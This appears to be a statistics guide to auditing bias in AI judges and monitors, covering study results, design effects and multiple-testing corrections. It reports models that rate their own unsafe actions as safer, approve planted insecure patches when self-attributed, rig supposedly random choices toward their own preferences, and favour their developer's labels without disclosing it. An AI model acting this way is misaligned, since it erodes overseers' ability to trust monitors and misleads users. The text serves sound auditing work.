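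The study's gender comparisons are a useful check on how much a rating moves for no good reason. For accepted papers, Gemini changed its rating in 33% of comparisons between a strong and a weak affiliation, and in 27% of comparisons between a male and a female name at MIT. The rating changes between names were nearly balanced, with 14.7% of comparisons favouring the male name and 12.5% the female one, while those between affiliations favoured the strong institution by more than three to one. How often a rating changes is therefore a poor measure of bias unless one also knows the direction of the changes.

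Some reviews explicitly mentioned the affiliation. In one, Gemini wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". But the researchers matched each name to the institution's country, so a preference for ETH Zurich over Lagos could partly be a preference for Swiss names over Nigerian ones.

The effect on decisions was smaller than the win rates suggest. The researchers set an acceptance threshold for each model from its ratings of papers without author information. QwQ 32B rated 21.4% of the rejected papers above its threshold when they named an author with a strong affiliation and 17.5% when the affiliation was weak, so most of the gain came from naming an author at all.

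### Counting flips in both directions

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges on 4,504 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which answer was better. They then altered each pair to push the judge towards the worse answer, using twelve kinds of alteration. Some made the worse answer longer, more confident or better formatted, or gave it a citation. Others added a note saying that most people preferred it. Seven of the judges were reward models, which developers use in training and which output only a score. The researchers tested these on only the 3,004 pairs suitable for them.

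The main measure, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the alterations, was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A correct verdict can only change for the worse, so this measure is above zero for any judge whose verdicts vary at random, even if the alterations have no effect on it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also counted the wrong verdicts that became correct and compared the two counts with McNemar's test.

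| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Net loss, as a share of all pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 118 | 1,087 | 21.5% | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 222 | 444 | 4.9% | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 291 | 384 | 2.1% | below 0.001 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 243 | 288 | 1.5% | 0.056 |

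For Claude, the test statistic with the continuity correction is (384 − 291 − 1)² / (384 + 291), or 12.5, which is clearly significant, but gains offset about three quarters of the losses. The Skywork reward model and DeepSeek-R1 look about equally vulnerable by the main measure, at 11.4% and 11.8%, but DeepSeek-R1 had two flips in the wrong direction for every one in the right direction. Skywork's flips were close to balanced, and it was the only one of the 18 judges without a significant result.

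That result does not rule out bias in Skywork. The test pools all twelve kinds of alteration, or nine for the reward models, so opposite effects could cancel. Only 3.6% of Skywork's correct verdicts became wrong when citations were added, but 20.4% did when attractive formatting was added, and a separate test of the formatting pairs might well have been significant.

The way the researchers built the altered pairs could also have hidden some bias. A Gemini model rewrote many of the answers, and a stronger Gemini model then removed pairs in which it no longer agreed with the human verdict. The remaining altered pairs had passed a check that the originals had not, so they may be easier to judge, which would produce more flips from wrong to correct.

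One of the study's results fits this explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, to resist the twelve cues, and the share of its correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. After training, it judged 77.4% of the altered pairs correctly but only 72.1% of the originals. The altered pairs may have been easier, or the judge may have learned to vote against confident or well-formatted answers. The latter would be a new bias in the opposite direction, but it would improve the judge's score on the main measure because the cue nearly always favoured the worse answer.

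### Subtracting the effect of repetition

McNemar's test deals with random variation by looking at the balance of flips. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured the variation directly. They sent each of 972 prompts to a judge twice without any change, then sent 13,251 altered versions once each. For each kind of alteration they calculated

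excess = share of verdicts that the alteration changed − share that repetition changed

The second term can be large. On pairs of answers to everyday questions, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 8.9% of its verdicts when it received the same prompt again. An alteration with no effect would therefore appear to change about one verdict in eleven.

The study compared language-model judges with *typed decision models*, new judges that return a probability for each allowed answer in a single step, without writing any text. Typed decision models are far cheaper to run, and most of them repeat nearly all their verdicts when rerun on the same input, which gives them an unfair advantage in a raw count of changed verdicts. By that count, the median typed decision model was more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests, but it was more robust in only three after subtracting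 the changes expected from a rerun alone.

Lukassen and colleagues also set a minimum size for a bias, counting one only when the whole 95% interval for the excess is above five percentage points. An equivalence test does the reverse, trying to show that a bias is below a limit. With 439 pairs of answers, the usual number in their tests, even a judge that gives the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated would need an observed excess of about 7.5 points to count as biased.

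All eight typed decision models showed bias by this rule, each in three to eight of the twelve tests. Emotional tone had the strongest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in a tone such as cheerful or angry, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. A claim that most people preferred an answer also swayed many of the models. Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6 points in that test, while two typed decision models built on it had excesses of 26 and 27 points. Something in the conversion to a typed decision model seems to have added to the bias, but the study could not determine what.

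For a judge that always repeats its verdicts, the second term of the subtraction is zero, so the excess includes every reaction to a change of wording, even reactions unrelated to bias. Rearranging the prompt alone changed about 5% of a typical typed decision model's verdicts. In one test, Lukassen and colleagues therefore included a control, a note that an answer's author was a software engineer. It had a median excess of 4 points, compared with 3 for a note that the author was, for example, a woman or a refugee. This suggests that any added note would have had a similar effect. Without the control, a reader might have mistaken the 3 points for prejudice.

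Where the researchers put a cue matters as well. Typed decision models tended to distrust answers with invented citations. When the citation was on the worse answer, the accuracy of the median model rose from 66% to 81%, which would look like a strength. When it was on the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. Earlier benchmarks put most cues only on the worse answer, so they would have missed this. (It is debatable whether distrust of an invented citation is a bias. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could settle this, and that the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional.)

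Bias is also harder to detect in a noisy judge. Solar Decide, the typed decision model that showed the fewest biases, changed about one in ten of its verdicts when cases were repeated. The extra variation widened its intervals so much that seven of its twelve tests were inconclusive.

### Position bias

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. An auditor can test for this just by swapping the two answers and counting how many verdicts change.

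In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers produced an excess of 37 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 points in GPT-4o, the two older judges. In five language models from 2026, the excess was at most 6 points. That is a large improvement, but an excess of 6 points on 439 pairs is too uncertain to show that the true figure is below 5. All eight typed decision models had the bias, with an excess of up to 24 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

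Results on other judges also vary widely. Zhou and colleagues showed each judge the better answer first, then moved it to second place. With the better answer first, the small model Qwen3-8B was right 86% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 was right 78% of the time. After the swap, nearly half of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts flipped, compared with 8% of DeepSeek-R1's. Without the swap, Qwen3-8B would have looked like the more accurate judge.

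For the same reason, a test that counts only correct and incorrect verdicts can miss position bias entirely. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, as it did in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, a judge that favours the first answer gains as many correct verdicts as it loses when the order of every pair is swapped, so McNemar's test on correctness would show no difference. To detect the bias, the auditor has to count votes for the first answer, or count all changed verdicts, as the excess does.

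Position bias is also one of the few biases that can be removed completely. An auditor can ask for each verdict with the answers in both orders and average the probabilities, so that neither answer benefits from its position. This doubles the number of verdicts needed, and it changed the typed decision models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Early work on *self-preference* reported that AI judges rated their own writing above writing by people and by other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that GPT-4 and two weaker models did this when they scored summaries. They expressed each preference as a share of the two summaries' combined score. If GPT-4 gave its own summary of an article 3.0 and another model's summary 2.0, the other model's share was 2/(2 + 3), or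 0.4. Equal scores would give 0.5. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly over those written by people, which they could also most easily tell apart from their own.

A share of 0.4 does not establish bias, because GPT-4's summary may have been better. The comparison with human summaries is especially doubtful, because the people may not have written better summaries than the models did. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and later researchers designed tests to distinguish favoritism from differences in quality.

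According to a summary by Khullar and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues traced judges' preference for their own text to familiarity in 2024, as judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, and their own text is. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025 that the preference extends to text from related models. If so, a developer can't avoid the bias just by having a different model from the same family do the judging.

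Using questions with checkable answers, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that self-preference leads to wrong verdicts mostly when the judge's own answer is wrong. A strong judge that votes for itself is often correct, so its overall rate of self-votes is a misleading measure of bias. Votes for its own wrong answers also need a baseline. When Roytburg and colleagues compared them with votes for other models' equally poor answers, only about half of the earlier results held up. The current evidence supports a real preference in some judges, but much of what the early studies measured was probably the quality of the judge's answers or its inability to solve the problem.

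### Monitors that rate their own actions

Self-preference concerns a choice between different answers. Khullar and colleagues studied *self-attribution bias*, in which a monitor rates the same action differently when its own model appears to have taken it. Because the action is the same, its quality cannot explain the difference in ratings.

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from itself. In the neutral format, the researchers started a new conversation and put the action in the user's turn. In the other formats, the model either rated an action in the same response that produced it or was asked in a follow-up to rate an action in its own previous turn. Developers may be tempted to use the follow-up format because it is simple and avoids processing the conversation again.

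In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and then rated them for correctness. Each problem has tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues used the *AUROC* to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting a tie as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

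| Who rated GPT-5's patches | Neutral format | Patch in the rater's previous turn | Patch in the same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not given | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A drop from 0.99 to 0.89 means that the monitor puts 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order instead of one.

Another experiment is closer to a count of flags. The researchers hid instructions in the code telling the model to write something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. None of these patches should have been approved. In one setting, self-attribution made the monitor five times more likely to approve such a patch. The practical harm depends on the original approval rate, because rises from 1% to 5% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

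The first section described five to ten lenient reversals for each harsh one. Even at five to one, twelve reversals would be enough for statistical significance, since a 10–2 split has a p-value of 0.039.

### Why fixed examples missed the effect

The second row of the table of AUROC values shows how a developer could overlook the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 separated the same GPT-5 patches almost perfectly when they were presented as though Claude had written them. The researchers found the same pattern when they paired many models as authors and monitors. The shift was usually largest when a model rated its own work, and often weak or absent when it rated another model's.

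Developers commonly test a monitor on a fixed set of actions that other models or people produced earlier. Such a test can fail to reveal bias even if it uses the deployed system's exact prompt format, because the monitor never rates anything it has just generated. A developer who set the alarm threshold from these results would miss more faulty or dangerous actions in deployment than expected from the test.

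Telling the monitor who wrote the patch does not reproduce the effect either. In the neutral format, Khullar and colleagues told the monitor that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. These monitors would therefore probably have passed the paired test in the previous section, which swaps the names on otherwise identical changes. An auditor has to let the model act and then ask for the rating the way the real system does.

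Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, models that had been forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Other fixed examples point the other way. When Khullar and colleagues attributed prepared essays to the monitor, seven of ten models rated them as more harmful on average, with mean shifts ranging from 0.74 points more lenient to 2.42 points harsher. Yet individual lenient changes outnumbered harsh ones. A count and a mean from the same data can point in opposite directions because a few large shifts can outweigh many small ones in an average.

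Whether a monitor is lenient towards its own model's work even in the neutral format is a separate question. A reader of an online summary by Khullar and colleagues suggested how to answer it without knowing how good each author's work is. Let S(A, B) be the average suspicion that monitor A expresses about actions by model B. For two models, M and N, the comparison is

own-work leniency = [S(M, N) + S(N, M)] / 2 − [S(M, M) + S(N, N)] / 2

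Each model appears once as monitor and once as author in each bracket. If the monitor's strictness and the author's riskiness add together to determine suspicion, both cancel, leaving any special treatment of a model's own work. The researchers replied with a chart of ratings for every pair of models and concluded that monitors showed little leniency toward their own work in the neutral format. Moving the action to a new conversation therefore seems to remove most of the bias. Asking the monitor to reason for longer did not reliably reduce it.

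Khullar and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and that they had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action on its own. The size of the effect over a long session of real work is unknown.

### Choices that were meant to be random

When a user asks for a random choice, the unbiased distribution of answers is known exactly. Betley and colleagues used this in their study of value leakage, in which a model's own preferences influence answers that the user wants to be neutral. They asked models to score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends in Los Angeles asked the model to choose one of two activities completely at random. Across 10,000 such pairings, the researchers compared each activity's score with how often the model chose it.

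The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-5.5. The researchers then gave the model a tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second. It could have used the time to choose fairly by deciding beforehand, for example, that an even digit meant the first activity. The correlation fell only to 0.53, and the model often looked at the time first and chose a rule afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 did this too. It had scored a climb up Mount Baldy at 73 and an expensive table at a nightclub at 20.5, and it used different rules to choose the climb after both an even and an odd result.

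With a tool that returned heads or tails, GPT-5.5's correlation fell to 0.14. Heads obviously means the first option, which leaves the model less room to adjust the rule. With 100 activities, a correlation has to be about 0.2 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.14 could be due to chance. Models that reasoned for longer were also less biased, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest setting.

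A correlation measures how consistently choices follow preferences, but not how far selection rates are from 50%. Each activity appeared in about 200 pairings, so chance alone would typically move its selection rate 3.5 points from 50%. If that were the only source of noise, a correlation of 0.82 could arise with true rates typically only 5 points from 50%.

To get a size, Betley and colleagues estimated what fraction of the choices were biased:

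biased fraction = 2(p − 0.5)

Here p is the share of pairings in which the model chose the activity it preferred. The formula assumes that the model always picks its favourite in a fraction b of the pairings, and that in the rest it chooses fairly and picks the favourite half the time. Then p = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2p − 1. If p is 75%, half of the choices were biased.

The assumption matters because the same 75% would result if the model favoured its preferred option in every choice, at odds of three to one. All the choices would then be biased, but none completely. The formula therefore gives the smallest fraction of biased choices that could explain the count, as long as the remaining choices were fair. It is also somewhat unclear whose preferences the model was following. A model may favour hiking over a nightclub because it thinks the user would be better off, and its scores for its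 own liking and for the user's welfare were closely related.

The researchers applied the same formula to estimates instead of coin tosses. For example, they asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in other runs, below it. The threshold was the model's own median estimate with no donation at stake, so an unbiased model would trigger the donation half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so they triggered it about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16 and triggered it 58% of the time.

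Counting can also detect selective advice. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. When the offer came from Anthropic, the model's developer, 50% of its answers cited a well-known paper on how employees can make dull jobs more interesting, compared with only 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic. Citing the paper is reasonable in either case, so no single answer was objectionable.

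### Grading with false labels

The same study also tested an AI agent as a judge, giving it a file of questions with four answers each and asking it to pick the best answer to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers randomly shuffled these labels before each session, so on average no label would have better answers than the others, and an unbiased judge would choose each one 25% of the time.

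Two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.4, more often picked answers labeled with the name of a more capable model. On general questions, each agent also preferred its own developer's stronger label to the rival developer's stronger label. On mathematical proofs, the Claude agent chose the Claude Opus 3 label 37% of the time and the GPT-4o label 26%, while the GPT agent showed no preference for its own developer's label. Neither agent told the user that it had taken the labels into account in any of its 250 sessions on each set of questions.

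The agents may have thought that Claude Opus 3 was the better model, in which case the bias would be a lazy shortcut rather than loyalty. But when the researchers asked the agents' models to rate how capable each labelled model was, the ratings did not match the agents' choices. The researchers conclude only that loyalty may be part of the explanation. Telling the agents to load only the columns they needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in the Claude agent but not in the GPT agent. Telling them exactly which columns to load removed it in both.

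Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that naming the author hardly changed a monitor's ratings. Their models and tasks were different, but so was the form of the verdict. Four answers by one model are often about equally good, so a slight preference may decide which one a judge picks. The same preference might not change a rating on a ten-point scale. Similarly, in most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests of typed decision models, a cue flipped 30% of the verdicts that the model had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those it had given with more than 90%. Forced choices between similar items are therefore a sensitive way to detect a bias, but they exaggerate how much it would matter when one item is clearly better.

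### Which effects would survive a stricter test?

Only Lukassen and colleagues required a bias to exceed a minimum size, which they set at five points. That margin can serve as a rough standard for the other studies if we compare it with the net effect, which is the share of all decisions that moved in one direction minus the share that moved in the other.

| Study | What it recorded | How it dealt with random variation | Net effect above five points? |
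|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Higher rating for one affiliation | Compared wins in both directions | In 4 of 9 models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Changed verdicts | Compared flips in both directions | In 12 of 18 judges |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Changed verdicts | Subtracted changes on repetition | In all 8 typed decision models, in some tests (using the excess) |
| Khullar and colleagues | Mostly scores, some approvals | Compared reversals in both directions | Probably, for approvals |
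| Betley and colleagues, grading task | Choices among four labels | Assigned labels at random | Yes, for Claude on proofs |

In the peer-review study, all nine models had a p-value below 0.01. But across all comparisons of ordinary ratings, the strong affiliation led by more than five points for only four models. The lead was largest for Gemini, at about 19 points, and was under two points for Llama 3.1 70B, the model with 19 wins out of 21. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 17 of 18 judges had significant results, but five of those 17, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, had a net loss below five points. A particular alteration may still have had a larger effect on any of these five.

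The results of Khullar and colleagues are harder to convert, because an AUROC or an average rating does not show how many decisions would change. That number depends on the threshold at which the monitor raises a flag. A fivefold increase in approvals is more than five percentage points if the original rate was above 1.25%. The bias's appearance in several tasks, always strongest when a model rates what it has just done, is better evidence for it than any single figure.

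The preference for the Claude Opus 3 label seems secure. Each of the 250 sessions involved ten questions, and an agent that decides to trust a label may do so for the whole file, so the choices within a session may not have been independent. In the worst case, the ten choices would carry no more information than one. The 95% interval around 37% would then run from about 31% to 43%, and even its lower end is more than five points above the 25% expected from an unbiased judge.

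## What if the decisions are not independent, or many tests are run?

The binomial test's p-value is valid only if the verdicts are independent and nobody ran other tests and picked the best result. Studies of AI reviewers often break both assumptions. An auditor can correct for the first problem if they know which verdicts belong together, and for the second if they know how many tests were run.

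### Why AI verdicts go together

Verdicts are correlated when something that varies from case to case affects several of them at once. The most common cause is repeated prompts, which are the easiest way to enlarge a sample. If a monitor flags a code change on the first run, it will probably flag it on the second. Researchers also write a few dozen templates and have a program fill in names and details, so many items share a plot. In real use, a monitor that reads several actions in one session evaluates them all in the same context.

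*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from the documentation of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts the attack worked in about half of the samples. Because four is the number of prompts rather than responses, nobody can calculate from it how often a single response was harmful.

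*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, calls pooling repeated answers a key statistical error and recommends analysing one average per question. It also points out that what to treat as a group depends on how the researchers drew their sample, not on correlation alone. For instance, all the verdicts in an audit usually come from one version of the monitor and share its quirks. This is not a problem if the auditor's claim is about that version, but the auditor has a sample of only one for a claim about the developer's monitors in general.

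### The design effect

Suppose a monitor reviews tasks m times each. Every verdict has the variance σ² = p(1 − p), and any two verdicts on the same task have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of flags on one task is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the verdicts were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent decisions that would carry as much information.

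In the example of 40 flags against 60, suppose the 1,000 reviews came from 50 tasks reviewed 20 times each, with 25 tasks for each author and a correlation of 0.2 between reviews of the same task. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the effective sample size is 1,000/4.8, or about 208. The chi-squared statistic falls from 4.44 to 4.44/4.8 = 0.93, and the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.34. A confidence interval for the difference would be about 2.2 times as wide (√4.8).

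Reviewing the same 50 tasks more times would hardly help, because as m grows, the effective sample size only approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ, here 50/0.2 = 250. Reviewing 500 tasks twice each would give an effective sample size of 833.

These numbers are realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.266 and a design effect of 6.06 for one outcome, which left an effective sample of 396. These figures imply about 2,400 answers, with 20 per prompt.

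When groups are large, even a tiny correlation matters. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, altered models' internal representations of ideas such as intention and used exact binomial tests to check whether judgments of blame moved as psychological theory predicts. They built one part of their question set from 11 templates. If a test used 3,300 such questions, 300 per template, a correlation of just 0.02 would give a design effect of 7 and leave about 470 effective questions. (Their criterion was strict in another way, since a judgment that did not move counted as a failure.)

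### When correlation helps

The design effect of 4.8 applies because each task belonged to only one author. If the monitor's own model happened to get several alarming tasks, its count would rise even without any bias in the monitor. If every task instead includes ten changes by each author, an alarming task raises both counts and does not affect the difference between them. Only the variation within tasks remains, which is a share 1 − ρ of the total.

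| How the 1,000 changes are arranged | Variance, compared with independent verdicts | p-value for 40 against 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, each with 20 changes by one author | 4.8 times | 0.34 |
| 1,000 unrelated changes | 1 | 0.035 |
| 50 tasks, each with 10 changes by each author | 0.8 times | 0.018 |

The last row assumes that any bias is about equally strong in every task. *Who Gets Named* contains both kinds of comparison. It widens the intervals for comparisons between prompts but not between models, because every model answered every prompt, so a design effect would "correct in the wrong direction".

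An auditor can estimate the correlation by comparing flag rates across tasks. With 20 reviews per task and an overall flag rate of 10%, these rates would have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points if verdicts were independent and 14.7 points if the correlation were 0.2. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the observed standard deviation to the one expected under independence.

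The auditor should do this separately for harmful and harmless items. A perfect monitor flags every harmful change on all its runs and never flags a harmless one, so its verdicts look completely correlated when the items are pooled, even though it makes no errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), two models that reason before answering seemed to have unusually high correlations until the analysis separated the items by their true state. The two authors also need separate estimates, because pooling them lets a real difference between them inflate the design effect, which makes that difference harder to detect. For one comparison in *Who Gets Named*, pooling raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

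### The beta-binomial model

The design effect corrects only the variance. The *beta-binomial model* describes the whole distribution of counts, by giving each task its own flag probability. It draws that probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation between verdicts on one task is 1/(a + b + 1). A flag rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.2 correspond to a = 0.4 and b = 3.6. The probability of k flags in m reviews of a task is then

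P(k) = C(m, k) × B(k + a, m − k + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, which standard software provides.

With 20 reviews per task, the model predicts no flags on 46% of tasks and eight or more on about 7%, while the binomial formula predicts 12% and 0.04%. The model fits a monitor whose flags are concentrated on a few tasks far better than the binomial formula does.

The difference is largest when flags are rare. Suppose a monitor raises no flags in 300 reviews (15 tasks reviewed 20 times each). If the reviews were independent, the upper bound on its flag rate would be 1%. With a correlation of 0.2 between reviews of the same task, the effective sample size is 62.5, and using that as the number of independent reviews gives a bound of 4.7%. The beta-binomial model gives 2.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this substitution a first-order heuristic. It warns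 that two distributions with the same variance can have quite different chances of producing zero flags.

### Resampling and permutation

Real tasks may not follow a beta distribution, and some may have far more reviews than others. *Resampling by item*, also known as the cluster bootstrap, needs no formula for the correlation. The auditor draws 50 tasks at random from the 50 in the sample, allowing repeats and keeping all the reviews of each task together, then recalculates the difference between the authors. The auditor repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a related method, the clustered standard error, for tests in which several questions concern one passage of text. This method measures how much the scores within a group vary together, so it gives the ordinary standard error if they are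 unrelated and counts each group as one observation if they are identical.

Both methods need many groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. The example has 25 tasks per author, which is uncomfortably few.

A *permutation test* works with fewer groups, because it compares the result with what the same verdicts would produce under the null hypothesis. If authorship makes no difference, the authors' names are interchangeable, so the auditor can shuffle them many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The shuffling has to match how the sample was built. The auditor shuffles names between whole tasks if each task has one author, or within each task if both authors appear in it, which holds the task's difficulty constant. *Who Gets Named*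 compares models with 20,000 shuffles within prompts and gets the same answer from the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. Lukassen and colleagues also permuted within items when they tested typed decision models.

With three tasks per author, a permutation test has only 20 ways to assign the names, so its two-sided p-value can't be below 2/20, or 0.1, however many times the monitor reviews each task.

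The design effect is enough for planning an audit. The beta-binomial model suits rare flags and counts of zero, if the tasks are the only source of correlation. Resampling is the natural way to get an interval when there are many groups, and a permutation test is the natural way to get a p-value when there are few.

### When counts vary less than the binomial predicts

Independent decisions with unequal probabilities err in the opposite direction. If decision i comes out as 1 with probability pᵢ, and the average probability is p̄, the variance of the count is

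np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term is the binomial variance, and the second can only reduce it.

Suppose an unbiased judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from its own model and one from another. Its own model's answer is better in exactly 50 pairs, and the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, so it should vote for its own model about 50 times. The binomial standard deviation is 5, but the actual standard deviation is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. A 40–60 split has a p-value of 0.057 in the binomial test, but this judge would produce a split at least that uneven only about twice in 1,000 such comparisons. The binomial test is therefore conservative and will miss real biases. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test recovers the lost statistical power by separating the pairs where the judge's own model did better from those where the other model did, then combining the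 results.

The reduction occurs only if the mix of pairs is fixed. If the auditor drew each pair at random from a large pool in which each side was better in half the pairs, the number of pairs favouring the judge's own model would vary. This would add back exactly the variation the formula subtracts, and the binomial test would be correct. Items of unequal difficulty therefore make the count more variable than the binomial only when several decisions share an item.

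### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on an unbiased monitor, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Tests multiply quickly. Five models, four authors and ten types of action make 200 combinations. (Testing the same growing data again and again has a similar effect, and needs sequential tests.)

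The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. With K tests at a threshold of 0.05/K, the chance of any false alarm is at most K × 0.05/K, or 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This holds however the tests are correlated. The correction lowers each test's power to detect a real bias, since with 200 tests a p-value must be below 0.00025.

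The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, published in 1995, accepts some false findings but limits their expected share. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i × 0.05/K. The largest i that passes sets the cut-off, and every result up to it counts as significant. Suppose an auditor compares two authors on ten types of action and gets these six smallest p-values, with the other four all above 0.2:

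| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |

Without correction, six results are significant. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.005, keeps two. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five, including the third, which misses its own threshold but is kept because the fifth meets its threshold. On average, at most 5% of the findings Benjamini-Hochberg keeps should be false if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. That error rate seems reasonable for deciding which biases to investigate further. An auditor who plans to accuse a developer based on one result has more reason to use Bonferroni.

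The auditor must decide beforehand which tests to correct as a group, because it is much harder for a result to reach significance when the correction covers 200 tests than when it covers four.

### 330 tests of changed decisions

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether irrelevant details changed the decisions of 11 language models in ten fields, such as hiring and lending. They wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in a person's name, the prestige of a source, or wording, such as "95% survival rate" instead of "5% death rate". This gave 330 combinations of model, field and kind of change. For each combination, they used an exact binomial test to check whether the model changed its decision in more than 5% of pairs, then corrected the results for multiple testing with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

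The 5% represents random variation, which Basu and Chakraborty estimated from 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. With 300 pairs, the Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 8%, so the null hypothesis is uncertain. A single figure also does not suit models that differ so much in stability. GLM-5 changed only 1.1% of its decisions across all the tests, which suggests that its random variation is well below 5%. A small bias in such a model could double or triple its rate of changed decisions without reaching the threshold.

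The larger problem is that most combinations had only ten pairs. If the true rate is 5%, the probability of three or more changes in ten is 1.2%, of four or more 0.1%, and of five or more 0.006%. The strictest Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 0.05/330, or 0.00015, so a combination needs five changes out of ten to pass on its own. Four would be enough only if at least seven combinations had four or more. Three could not be enough, because about 76 combinations would each need at least three changes, and the models made only 140 changes in total.

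Even a large bias would rarely produce the five changes in ten needed to pass. The highest average rate was 22.6%, for changes of source in financial decisions, and a model with that rate would reach five only about 5% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty do not say in the paper how many of the 330 tests remained significant after the correction. They state that 50 pairs would give 80% power to detect a rate of 10%, but an exact calculation gives about 38%, because the test needs at least six changes in 50 and a rate of 10% produces five on average.

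Their main conclusions are based on figures pooled over the models, with about 110 pairs for each combination of field and kind of change. Only three of the 30 intervals lie wholly above 5%, two in finance and one in hiring. These intervals treat all the pairs as independent. If the 11 models saw the same ten scenarios, and verdicts on the same scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the 106 pairs behind the 22.6% figure would provide only as much information as about 36 independent pairs. The interval would widen from 16–31% to about 12–38%, which still excludes 5%, so the finding about finance seems reliable. The broader claim that prestige and wording matter more than names depends heavily on the finance results. Without them, the average rates for prestige and wording are 3.9% and 3.3%, both below the assumed noise.

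### Testing the number of significant results

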